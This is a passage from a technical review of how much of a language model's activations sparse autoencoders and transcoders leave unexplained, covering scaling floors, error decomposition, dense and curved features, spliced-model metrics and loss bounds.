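A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. The error still matters, because it may contain something that the list of active features omits. The obvious way to shrink it is to use a larger dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this goes on GPT-4, in work that OpenAI first released in 2024. They trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million features on activations from late in the network. The error kept falling as the SAEs grew, but a formula with a constant term fitted the results substantially better than one that approaches zero:

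fraction of variance unexplained = 0.09 + 0.056 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁴

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. The formula gives 0.24 when C is one hundred-thousandth, and still gives 0.15 when the SAE gets as much compute as GPT-4 did, which is far more than Gao and colleagues used.

This floor is extrapolated from a trend and is not a mathematical limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store every possible activation as its own feature and make no error, though it would explain nothing. The floor's height is also uncertain. Another formula they fitted, using fully trained SAEs, gives about 0.20 with 32 active features and 0.18 with 128.

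A floor on unexplained variance is easy to miss when the dictionaries tested span a narrow range of sizes. Zhuo and colleagues varied the dictionary size of their cross-layer transcoders from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and found that each doubling reduced the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent, with no sign of a floor. Even if that rate continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

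Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. A control experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this idea. Doubling the dictionary reduced the error by about 16 per cent on activations from GPT-2 small, but by only 3 per cent on random vectors with the same number of dimensions. With a mixture of structure and noise, the error would therefore fall and then level off as the dictionary grows. But any other component that SAEs learn very slowly would have the same effect, so we can't infer from this pattern whether the remainder is noise.

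The part of a network's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct matters to the network's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with their largest autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the remainder directly. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They left out the first 200 or so tokens of every passage, which SAEs find easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted two linear rules, and they tested both on the other 97,000:

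‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a · x + constant

x − x̂ ≈ Bx + constant

The rule with the vector a predicts only the size of the error, while the rule with the matrix B predicts the whole error vector. R² measures how well each rule does, as the share of the variation it predicts.

The size of the error turned out to be highly predictable, with an R² between 70 and 95 per cent for most SAEs and lower values in the first and last few layers. The R² for the error vector ranged from 15 to 72 per cent. It was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries and for those with more active features. (This figure is an average over the coordinates of the vector, and Shi and colleagues warn that it needn't equal the predictable share of the total error.)

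The rule does more than correct the length of the reconstructions, although that correction could explain part of the result. Reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs are about 10 per cent shorter than the true activations, so a rule that only restored the missing length would score above zero. Its predictions would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

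### Three parts of the remainder

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with about 60 active features and dictionaries of different sizes n. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × n⁻⁰·³¹⁷

| Dictionary size | Unexplained, by this formula |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.19 |

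Engels and colleagues then added the linear prediction of the error to each reconstruction and measured the variance still unexplained, which they call the *nonlinear error*. It stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. Larger SAEs have smaller errors, but a smaller share of each error is linearly predictable, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

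This divides the error into three parts. The first shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the paper attributes it to *absent features*, which a larger SAE would learn. The second, the *nonlinear error*, doesn't shrink. The third, the *linear error*, can be predicted by a linear rule but, according to the fitted curve, would remain however large the dictionary became.

In two middle layers, layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the nonlinear error stayed flat as dictionary size increased. In four other layers it seemed to fall somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. The error also fell when more features could be active.

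Large and small SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens. A larger SAE's error on each token is roughly a smaller SAE's error multiplied by a constant that is the same for all tokens, though this approximation gets worse as the difference in size grows. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with dictionary size while the nonlinear error on each token stayed about the same. A larger dictionary therefore lowers the average error but still reconstructs most of the difficult tokens poorly.

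### What a linear rule can tell us about missing features

If an SAE misses a feature that is perpendicular to all the others, its error is the activation's component along that feature, which a linear rule predicts perfectly. The error's size can be predictable for a similar reason. Suppose an SAE misses two such features, one that is either absent or present at strength 2 and another that is either absent or present at strength 3. The squared length of the error is then 0, 4, 9 or 13. A linear rule gives exactly these numbers by adding 2 times the activation's component along the first feature to 3 times its component along the second.

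However, an SAE's error can be predictable even when the SAE has missed no features. If an SAE finds every feature but returns the activation x at 90 per cent of its length, its error is 0.1x, which is a linear function of x. The error is also predictable if one direction of the activation carries only random noise and the SAE ignores it, because the noise is part of the activation and a linear rule can recover it exactly.

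Unpredictable errors don't rule out missing features either. Suppose 8,000 independent features share 2,000 dimensions, all vary equally, and their directions are evenly spread. If the SAE misses one of them, the best linear rule predicts only 2,000 ÷ 8,000, or 25 per cent, of the error, because the other features overlap with the missing one. An SAE can also make unpredictable errors on features it has learned. If a feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the SAE ignores strengths below 0.5, the best linear rule predicts only 20 per cent of the error.

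Looking for specific features gives better evidence that some are missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes a test by Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Shi and colleagues describe another test, in which researchers identified the features in a larger SAE that had no close match in a smaller one. Adding these features to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by about 10 per cent.

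Engels and colleagues offer a model that would explain their measurements:

error = absent features + dense part + introduced error

The *dense part* is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of features. The *introduced error* arises when the SAE gets the directions or strengths of its own features wrong. They suggest that the predictable error is mostly absent features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

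They tested this on artificial activations whose composition they knew. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations and deleted some features from the dictionary. They added random noise to the activations to represent the dense part, and to the new reconstructions to represent introduced error. The estimates correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. But when they built activations from 100,000 random directions instead, the method gave the wrong pattern even without noise. Its estimates for a real network are therefore reliable only if the network's features are arranged much like an SAE's, which is part of what the method is meant to find out.

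Other tests confirm that the two kinds of error differ slightly. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for those trained on the linear error. The features learned from the nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These results are consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer unlearned features, but a five-point gap is too small to show that it contains none.

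### When the remainder can count as noise

An auditor can safely treat what the SAE leaves out as noise if knowing it in addition to the code wouldn't improve any prediction relevant to the audit. This is the closure condition from earlier sections. A small remainder with no visible pattern can still fail this condition, because a direction with little variance can have a large effect on the output.

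Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error, the part of the remainder that looks least like features, fails this test on average. They inserted SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each recovered roughly the share of the lost cross-entropy that its size would suggest, though the linear error may have done slightly better.

### The dispute over "pathological" errors

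In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological. If SAEs systematically lost the information that most affects the network's output, a low reconstruction error would be even weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears.

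Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that the random errors were a poor baseline. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions but vary far more in some directions than in others. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all 768, including many that the network barely uses. If later layers respond to only 20 dimensions, a random error has about 2.6 per cent of its squared length there, while an error of the same length with half its squared length there has 19 times as much. SAE errors could therefore have a much larger effect than random ones simply because they lie where activations normally vary.

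Their improved baseline subtracts one random vector from another, both drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations, to get a direction in which activations plausibly differ. Subtracting one real activation from another gave similar results. An earlier baseline of Heimersheim's had subtracted the activation under test, which by itself changes the output a lot. In tests on about two million tokens, the effect of SAE errors was generally much closer to these new baselines, and in layer 6 it was nearly the same. But Daniel Lee, in his longer account of the experiments, notes considerable variation between layers, which the new baseline doesn't explain.

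The reply removes the main reason to think that SAE errors are unusually harmful, at least in GPT-2 small, but they may still be harmful. The new baseline moves the activation in the directions that distinguish one real input from another, so an error with the same effect as such a move may well change what the activation represents. The comparison also uses averages, which could hide a few severe errors among many mild ones.

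Lee also discusses *end-to-end* SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's output instead of the activation. Their reconstructions are further from the true activations but change the output less. When the experiments extended these errors, the effect on the output stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. Lee suspects that the training exploits parts of the activation space that real inputs rarely reach. If so, a small effect on the output wouldn't mean that the code describes the activation well.

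### Removing the errors from a circuit

Researchers can test what the errors do by removing them while the model performs a task. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues traced the features behind a prediction and kept each SAE's error as a separate part of the resulting circuit. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit, while removing those at the outputs of attention and MLP blocks did less damage.

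Researchers ran follow-up experiments on how Gemma 2 2B matches a verb to its subject when another noun comes between them. After "The keys that the man holds", for example, the next verb should be "are", not "is". They scored performance from 0, when every component is set to its average value, to 1, for the unmodified model. Replacing the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced the score to 0.13.

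Much of this damage came from features that the model could no longer compute. When the researchers kept the errors at their average values but restored the 25 most influential features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers had evidently been feeding into those features. No single layer was responsible. Removing the errors from a few adjacent layers had a moderate effect, while removing them from all of layers 11 to 18 lowered the score to about 0.3.

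When the researchers replaced an error with the one from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. The errors must therefore differ between singular and plural subjects in a way that the network uses. Removing them may also make later layers malfunction, because it leaves an activation unlike any the network normally produces. The experiment didn't separate linear from nonlinear error.

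These figures come from one grammatical task and from sentences on which the model was confident. Other parts of a network can also compensate for a missing part, which makes the size of such effects hard to interpret. But the results are enough to show that the part a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained can be essential to a computation. An auditor who read only the features in the middle layers would have missed something the model needs to choose the verb.

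### Features that are active much of the time

A sparsity penalty favors features that are rarely active. A feature for something the network represents on almost every token, such as the token's position in the text, adds to the penalty almost every time. Many SAEs nevertheless learn some *dense* features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and researchers used to wonder whether these were by-products of training.

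Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether an SAE's dense features reflect something in the activations it is trained on, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They deleted all the directions spanned by these features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the dense features must reflect something in the activations themselves.

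Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's feature values can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a quantity can account for one of the few active features on most tokens.

Several dense features have identifiable functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others come in pairs that seem to mark which of two topics the text is currently about, and the topics change from text to text. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and health care from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature or the other in such pairs and asked a language model to judge which topic the continuation matched. For the pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided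 in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when its examples came from the same passage, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other passages. A fixed label for such a feature would therefore mislead an auditor.

Another pair helps control how confident the model's predictions are. Its direction has almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens, but it lengthens the activation, so the network's final rescaling shrinks the part that does affect them. For example, if the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the perpendicular part along the pair's direction has length 4, the activation has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the perpendicular part, the first part would have length 1 and the predictions would be more confident. Consistent with this, deleting the pair's direction made the predictions more confident, and the effect was much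 smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the rescaling.

SAEs did learn these features, so they are only indirect evidence about the remainder, but they show that dense structure exists and that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues add that, under a sparsity penalty, an SAE can reach a lower training loss by leaving such structure out. If the remainder contains more dense structure, treating the remainder as noise would remove information about position, topic or confidence from nearly every token. These errors would be systematic and wouldn't average out over a long text.

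### Features that lie on curves

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations by adding up directions, but some concepts seem to lie on curves. Shi and colleagues describe circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months in several language models. In two of these models, changing only the two dimensions that contain the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and the SAE represents each by scaling the nearest of 12 evenly spaced feature directions. This leaves about 2.3 per cent of the squared length unexplained. Doubling the dictionary to 24 directions cuts this to 0.6 per cent, roughly a quarter as much. Two neighbouring features together would represent every point exactly, but that would use two active features for one position on the circle. Curvature alone therefore doesn't put a permanent lower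 limit on the error, as Shi and colleagues also point out. It becomes a problem when many curved concepts must share a limited number of active features.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 844 public SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they measured how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows and compared this rate with the shape of the set of activations. They described shape mainly by two measures, curvature and *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which one can move while staying within the set.

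Error fell more slowly in layers with more curvature. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation between layers, and for 87 per cent when Zaher and colleagues predicted each layer from the others. Because curvature and depth tend to rise together, they also held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension predicted the held-out layers with an R² of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger, better than any formula based on depth alone.

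To separate the effects of curvature and intrinsic dimension, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces that varied the two independently. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature only 9 per cent. Curvature explained 51 per cent of the variation in the error that remained with the largest dictionary, and intrinsic dimension 23 per cent. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, but this was an easy test because those surfaces had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs had 32 active features to cover them.

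The evidence that curvature causes the floor in real networks is weaker. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor. Only six layers had enough sizes. Within each model, those with more curvature and a higher intrinsic dimension had higher floors. The larger SAEs had also received different amounts of training. Zaher and colleagues conclude only that some of the error shrinks slowly over the sizes that researchers can train.

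Curvature comes closest of the explanations to justifying the word "noise". If curvature is the cause, the leftover is much like a rounding error, the difference between a point on a curve and its nearest approximation, and it stays small if the features are close enough together. But the list of features would still mislead a reader, because it would show a dozen separate concepts where the network has one continuous quantity.

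### Errors that the SAE itself introduces

An encoder can miss features that its dictionary contains, as in the toy SAE from the first section. To measure how much of the remainder this causes, Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoders with a step-by-step search, using the same number of active features. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed.

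The search isn't guaranteed to find the best code, but this result suggests that weak encoders cause little of the nonlinear error. The remaining possible source is the dictionary. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, SAEs with too few active features learned mixtures of the true directions, which no encoder can undo with a limited number of active features. Errors introduced this way might explain why the nonlinear error falls when more features are allowed to be active, though nobody has shown that they do.

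An error that comes entirely from the SAE doesn't correspond to anything in the original network, so an auditor who wants to know what the network contains can ignore the error's content. A large error of this kind is still a warning, because it means that the listed features, which the auditor does read, have the wrong directions or strengths on that input.

### Making the remainder smaller

Engels and colleagues had more success with information from the previous layer. They tried to predict the errors in layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of the two blocks, which together add up to layer 20's activation. Each reconstruction predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, and between 6 and 10 per cent of the total error. Neighbouring SAEs therefore capture some of what one SAE omits, but miss most of it. Layer 20's own reconstruction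 predicted 50 per cent of the nonlinear error, but this is partly automatic, because the error is defined using that reconstruction. They also suggest giving SAEs a small extra channel for dense structure, so that the sparse features don't have to represent it.

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B only on medical text, using about 50 million tokens of questions and answers. At every level of sparsity, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and a linear rule could predict less of their remaining error.

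We would expect this if much of the linear error consists of absent features, because a dictionary that doesn't need features for poetry or computer code has room for features for rare diseases. The comparison favours the medical SAEs, though, because it uses the kind of text they were trained on. A nonlinear error also remained, so the results don't establish O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires.

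An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour can't choose the domain in advance. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data activate more features and often have a larger reconstruction error. The error measured on ordinary text may therefore understate the error on the unusual prompts that auditors most need to examine.

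## How outputs change when one layer is replaced

An SAE can explain almost all the variance in a layer's activations and still lose much of what they contain. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Very large values in a few dimensions put 99.9 per cent of that layer's variance along a single direction. The SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, but only 67 per cent of the variance outside that direction.

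Testing a spliced model doesn't depend on variance, because the later layers determine how much each error affects the predictions. Only one layer changes, so any difference between the spliced model's predictions and the original's comes from that layer's SAE. Researchers usually reduce the comparison to an average score, and each common score omits some information.

### What each score hides

The loss-recovered score depends on how much zeroing a layer's activations raises the loss, which varies between layers. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The SAE at layer 1 raised cross-entropy by 0.099 and the one at layer 2 by 0.075, but layer 1 had the better loss-recovered score, 98.7 per cent against 98.3. These figures imply that zeroing the activations raises the loss by about 7.6 at layer 1 and 4.4 at layer 2, so the same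 increase in loss from an SAE lowers the score less at layer 1.

KL divergence needs no such baseline, but it weights each token by the probability that the original model gave it. If the original gives a harmful continuation a probability of 1 per cent and the spliced model gives it 0.01 per cent, the behaviour has almost disappeared, but the KL divergence is only about 0.04.

This change does not affect top-1 agreement, because the harmful continuation was never the top prediction. Top-1 agreement can also be high because much ordinary text is easy to predict. If the two models agree on the 60 per cent of tokens that the context almost determines, and on half of the rest, their agreement is 80 per cent.

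### A bound on the original model's loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal turn the splicing experiment into a guarantee about the original model's average loss. They measure loss in bits per token, so one extra bit means that the correct token gets half as much probability. (The losses from other studies are in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) Ordinary loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. They therefore mix each prediction half and half with a uniform guess:

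p̃ = 0.5p + 0.5/V

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, which has about 128,000, the loss then always lies between about 1 and 18 bits. The exact width of this range, Δ, is 16.97 bits.

Before the test, they run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of web text, keep the 64 strongest features on each token, and collect every feature that appears into a *pool*. Their *proxy* is a spliced model that may use only features from the pool. If M is the original model and R is a model's true average loss, then

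R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + loss gap + Δ × mismatch

The *loss gap* is the average absolute difference between the original and spliced models' losses on the same passage. The *mismatch* is the probability that a passage needs a feature outside the pool.

The proof takes two steps. First, the original model's loss on any passage is at most the spliced model's loss plus the difference between the two losses, and this difference averages to the loss gap. Second, the spliced model and the proxy are identical on passages whose features all belong to the pool. On other passages, their losses differ by at most Δ, which adds at most Δ × mismatch to the average loss.

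Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate all three terms on N fresh passages of 32 tokens each. A sample average can be too low by chance, but Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it is likely to be when every value lies in a known range. Allowing each of the three estimates a failure probability of δ/3 gives their theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(M) ≤ measured proxy loss + measured gap + Δ × measured mismatch + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ) ÷ 2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ) ÷ 2N)

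For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 passages and δ = 0.05, the measured terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049, and the two margins total 0.748. Adding these gives an upper bound of about 7.92 bits on the original model's average loss, with 95 per cent confidence.

They call such a bound *non-vacuous* if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess, log₂V. They also calculate a stricter version that holds simultaneously for every possible pool of the same size. Its margin is larger and grows with the logarithm of the number of possible pools.

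### Results for three models

| Bits per token | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's measured loss | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Proxy's measured loss | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Bound without the SAE | 7.62 | 6.34 | 5.59 |
| Bound through the SAE | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Stricter bound through the SAE | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |
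| Passages used | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |

The last row gives the first sample size at which the stricter bound beat a uniform guess. GPT-2 Small needed the fewest passages, but the SAEs and layers also differ between models, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to certify.

As a control, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal randomly reassigned the feature values so that each multiplied the wrong feature's direction. The loss gap grew substantially in all three models, although the number and strength of the active features stayed the same. The reconstructions therefore depend on the directions the SAE learned, which is a modest but necessary condition for the features to mean anything.

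### Llama-3-8B layer by layer

The choice of layer makes an enormous difference in Llama-3-8B, whose original loss on this text is 5.29 bits:

| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Bound with unlimited passages (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
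| 20 | 3.45 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

With the SAE at layer 4, the model predicts text barely better than a uniform guess. At the first four layers in the table, the bound would stay at or above 16.97 bits however many passages were used. Even at layer 30, the spliced model's top prediction differs from the original's on a third of tokens. The loss gap there almost equals the rise in average loss, so the spliced model must have done worse on nearly every passage.

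The scores don't always rank the layers in the same order. From layer 24 to layer 28, top-1 agreement improves while KL divergence gets worse. On WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question, the original model gets 70.5 per cent right. The proxy gets 64.6 per cent at layer 24 and 61.9 per cent at layer 30, although the loss gap is nearly three times as large at layer 24. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test with four possible answers per question, follows the loss more closely. The original model scores 63.4 per cent, and the proxy scores 27.3 per cent at layer 4 and 58.2 per cent at layer 30.

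The effect also varies between prompts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tried two short logic puzzles at layer 24. On one, about a violinist who is not silent on stage, the KL divergence was 0.01 bits. On the other, about an enzyme that is not insoluble, it was 1.47 bits and the spliced model's top prediction was wrong.

### Local error and later amplification

A large loss gap at an early layer could mean that the SAE describes that layer badly, or that the many later layers amplify a small error. The error-growth formula allows for both, but the size of the amplification has to be measured. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal separated the two effects by running the true activation and its reconstruction through only h further layers and computing the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. The divergence mostly reflects the SAE's own error when h is 0 or 1, and its growth as h increases shows how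 the later layers change that error.

At layers 4 and 8, the reconstruction immediately caused a noticeable divergence, which grew sharply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20, the divergence started lower but built up over the rest of the network. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and hardly grew. The divergences differed between layers even at small h, so the number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation. The late SAEs' low divergence seems to come from both smaller errors and weaker amplification.

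This test measures KL divergence, not the distance between activations, so it doesn't give a value for the amplification factor. An existing error that doesn't yet affect the distributions would also look like amplification when it starts to affect them. The pattern isn't general either, since in GPT-2 Small the bounds for six layers from 0 to 10 are close together.

### Fewer active features than in training

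Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features in every SAE to make the three models comparable. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B were trained without such a limit. Those for Llama-3-8B are TopK SAEs, which are trained with one, so adding a limit after training can't explain their errors at early layers. However, their limit in training was 192 features, three times the limit in the test.

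At layer 30, the stricter bound needed fewer passages to beat a uniform guess when more features were active. It first did so after about 774,000 passages with 16 active features, 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. Part of this difference comes from the penalty for the number of possible pools, which may also change. The appendix varies the number of active features at only one representative layer per model and never restores it to 192, so it doesn't show how much of the 10.4-bit gap at layer 4 would remain if the SAE ran as its designers intended.

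The SAEs that Zeng and colleagues trained for each layer of Llama-3.2-1B suggest that much of it might disappear. Those SAEs also have 64 active features, but were trained with that number. They raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats at each of layers 0 to 6 and by 0.39 nats, the largest increase, at the last layer. This is the reverse of the pattern in Llama-3-8B. The models and dictionaries both differ in size, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it does show that early layers aren't always the hardest to replace.

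The first token of each passage may also contribute. In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction carries 97 per cent of the variance, but only 3 per cent without the first position. Later positions attend to outliers of this kind, so an SAE that distorts the first activation could damage every prediction in the passage. When they handled the dominant direction separately from the SAE, the damage from splicing fell by up to 44 per cent in the models where that direction dominates. The same problem may have affected the early layers of Llama-3-8B, but nobody seems to have tested this.

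### What the certificate establishes

"Non-vacuous" sets a low bar. The bound includes the SAE's damage twice, once in the proxy's loss and again in the loss gap. For Llama-3-8B, with many passages and little mismatch, it comes to roughly

5.29 + 2 × loss gap

This is below 16.97 whenever the loss gap is below 5.84 bits. An SAE could therefore pass even if it reduced the smoothed probability of the correct token by a factor of about 57 (geometric mean). Layer 20 passes, although the spliced model's top prediction differs from the original's on 64 per cent of tokens.

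Nobody needs an SAE to bound the original model's loss. One can measure that loss directly and apply Hoeffding's inequality once:

R(M) ≤ measured loss + Δ√(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2N)

For Llama-3-8B, this gives 5.59 bits instead of 8.24. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter, but argue that the longer route tests something different, whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support any bound.

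The loss gap alone is a more direct answer to that question. With 10,000 passages, the same inequality gives an upper limit of 1.12 bits on the gap at layer 30, with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is on the difference between the two models, which is what an auditor wants to know, and it requires no comparison with a uniform guess.

The pool contributes even less. If it contained the whole dictionary, there would be no mismatch and only one possible pool, so both penalties would vanish. With a smaller pool, the bound can change a lot while the SAE's behaviour stays the same. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal built the pool from 0.28 million tokens instead of 2.24 million, the bound for layer 30 rose from 7.92 to 12.05 bits, while the proxy's loss and the loss gap hardly changed. When they dropped every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times, about 17,400 in all, the mismatch rose to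 89 per cent and the bound to 22.9 bits, far worse than a uniform guess, while the proxy's measured loss went from 6.2064 to 6.2065.

They also tested the certificate on corrupted text. It remained non-vacuous when they replaced 15 per cent of the tokens at random, but became vacuous on sequences of entirely random tokens. The second result would occur even with a perfect SAE, at least if every token is equally likely, because no model can predict such sequences better than a uniform guess.

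### Training SAEs on the network's outputs

If the outputs are what should match, one can train the SAE on them directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, introduced the end-to-end SAEs mentioned in the last section and tested them on GPT-2 small. In place of the reconstruction error, these SAEs minimise

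KL divergence between the two models' outputs + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

while the network's own weights stay fixed. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE used 69.4 active features and raised cross-entropy by 0.145. An end-to-end SAE did the same amount of damage, 0.144, with only 27.5. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to spend many of their features on variation that hardly affects the output.

However, the activations at later layers were much further from the original model's than with the ordinary SAE, so the spliced model reached similar outputs through different intermediate computations. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting values also learned quite different features, whereas two ordinary SAEs learned similar ones.

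Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report the same contrast for transcoders in a small four-layer model. They matched each feature with the most similar feature from a second training run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders but 0.44 for those trained on the outputs. They are unsure how much weight to give such comparisons, since a network may have more than one correct decomposition. Still, if different lists of features reproduce the outputs equally well, an auditor can't determine from matching outputs which list, if any, describes the network's own steps.

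Braun and colleagues foresaw this problem and trained another version with an extra penalty, the squared difference between the two models' activations averaged over the later layers. This version used 36.8 active features per token, about nine more than the version trained on the outputs alone, and raised cross-entropy by 0.125. Its activations in the later layers were about as close to the original's as the ordinary SAE's were, and its features were similar from one training run to the next. Both kinds of end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

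*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trains an SAE in the ordinary way and adds the KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in cross-entropy caused by the SAE by 20 to 50 per cent, about as much as full end-to-end training did, with less compute. Keeping the reconstruction error in the loss is important, because many different activations can lead to the same output.

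Several other small adjustments gave similar improvements, but combining them added little. One of them, a rank-two matrix added to the SAE's weights, gave more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share some easily corrected source of error. But the features scored better on some of the tests in SAEBench and worse on others. So a large part of an SAE's behavioural divergence may indicate little about the quality of its features, and removing that part doesn't make them more trustworthy.

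When many layers have transcoders, training on outputs can hide errors in another way, because a later transcoder can compensate for an earlier one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a "bridging" penalty that could discourage this. The method feeds activations from each model through the remaining layers of the other and penalizes any resulting change in the output.

### When a reconstruction predicts better than the original

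Zeng and colleagues report a spliced model that predicted text better than the original. For each token, their SAE, ScopeSAE, uses the gradient to find the layer whose activation contributes most to the prediction, and reconstructs the activation there. In Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 active features, cross-entropy fell by 0.20 and loss recovered reached 103 per cent, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised cross-entropy by 0.10. ScopeSAE also lowered cross-entropy in three other models, by between 0.12 and 1.15.

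Knowing the correct answer doesn't explain the improvement. The method normally uses the true next token to choose the layer, but the loss fell by about as much when Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead.

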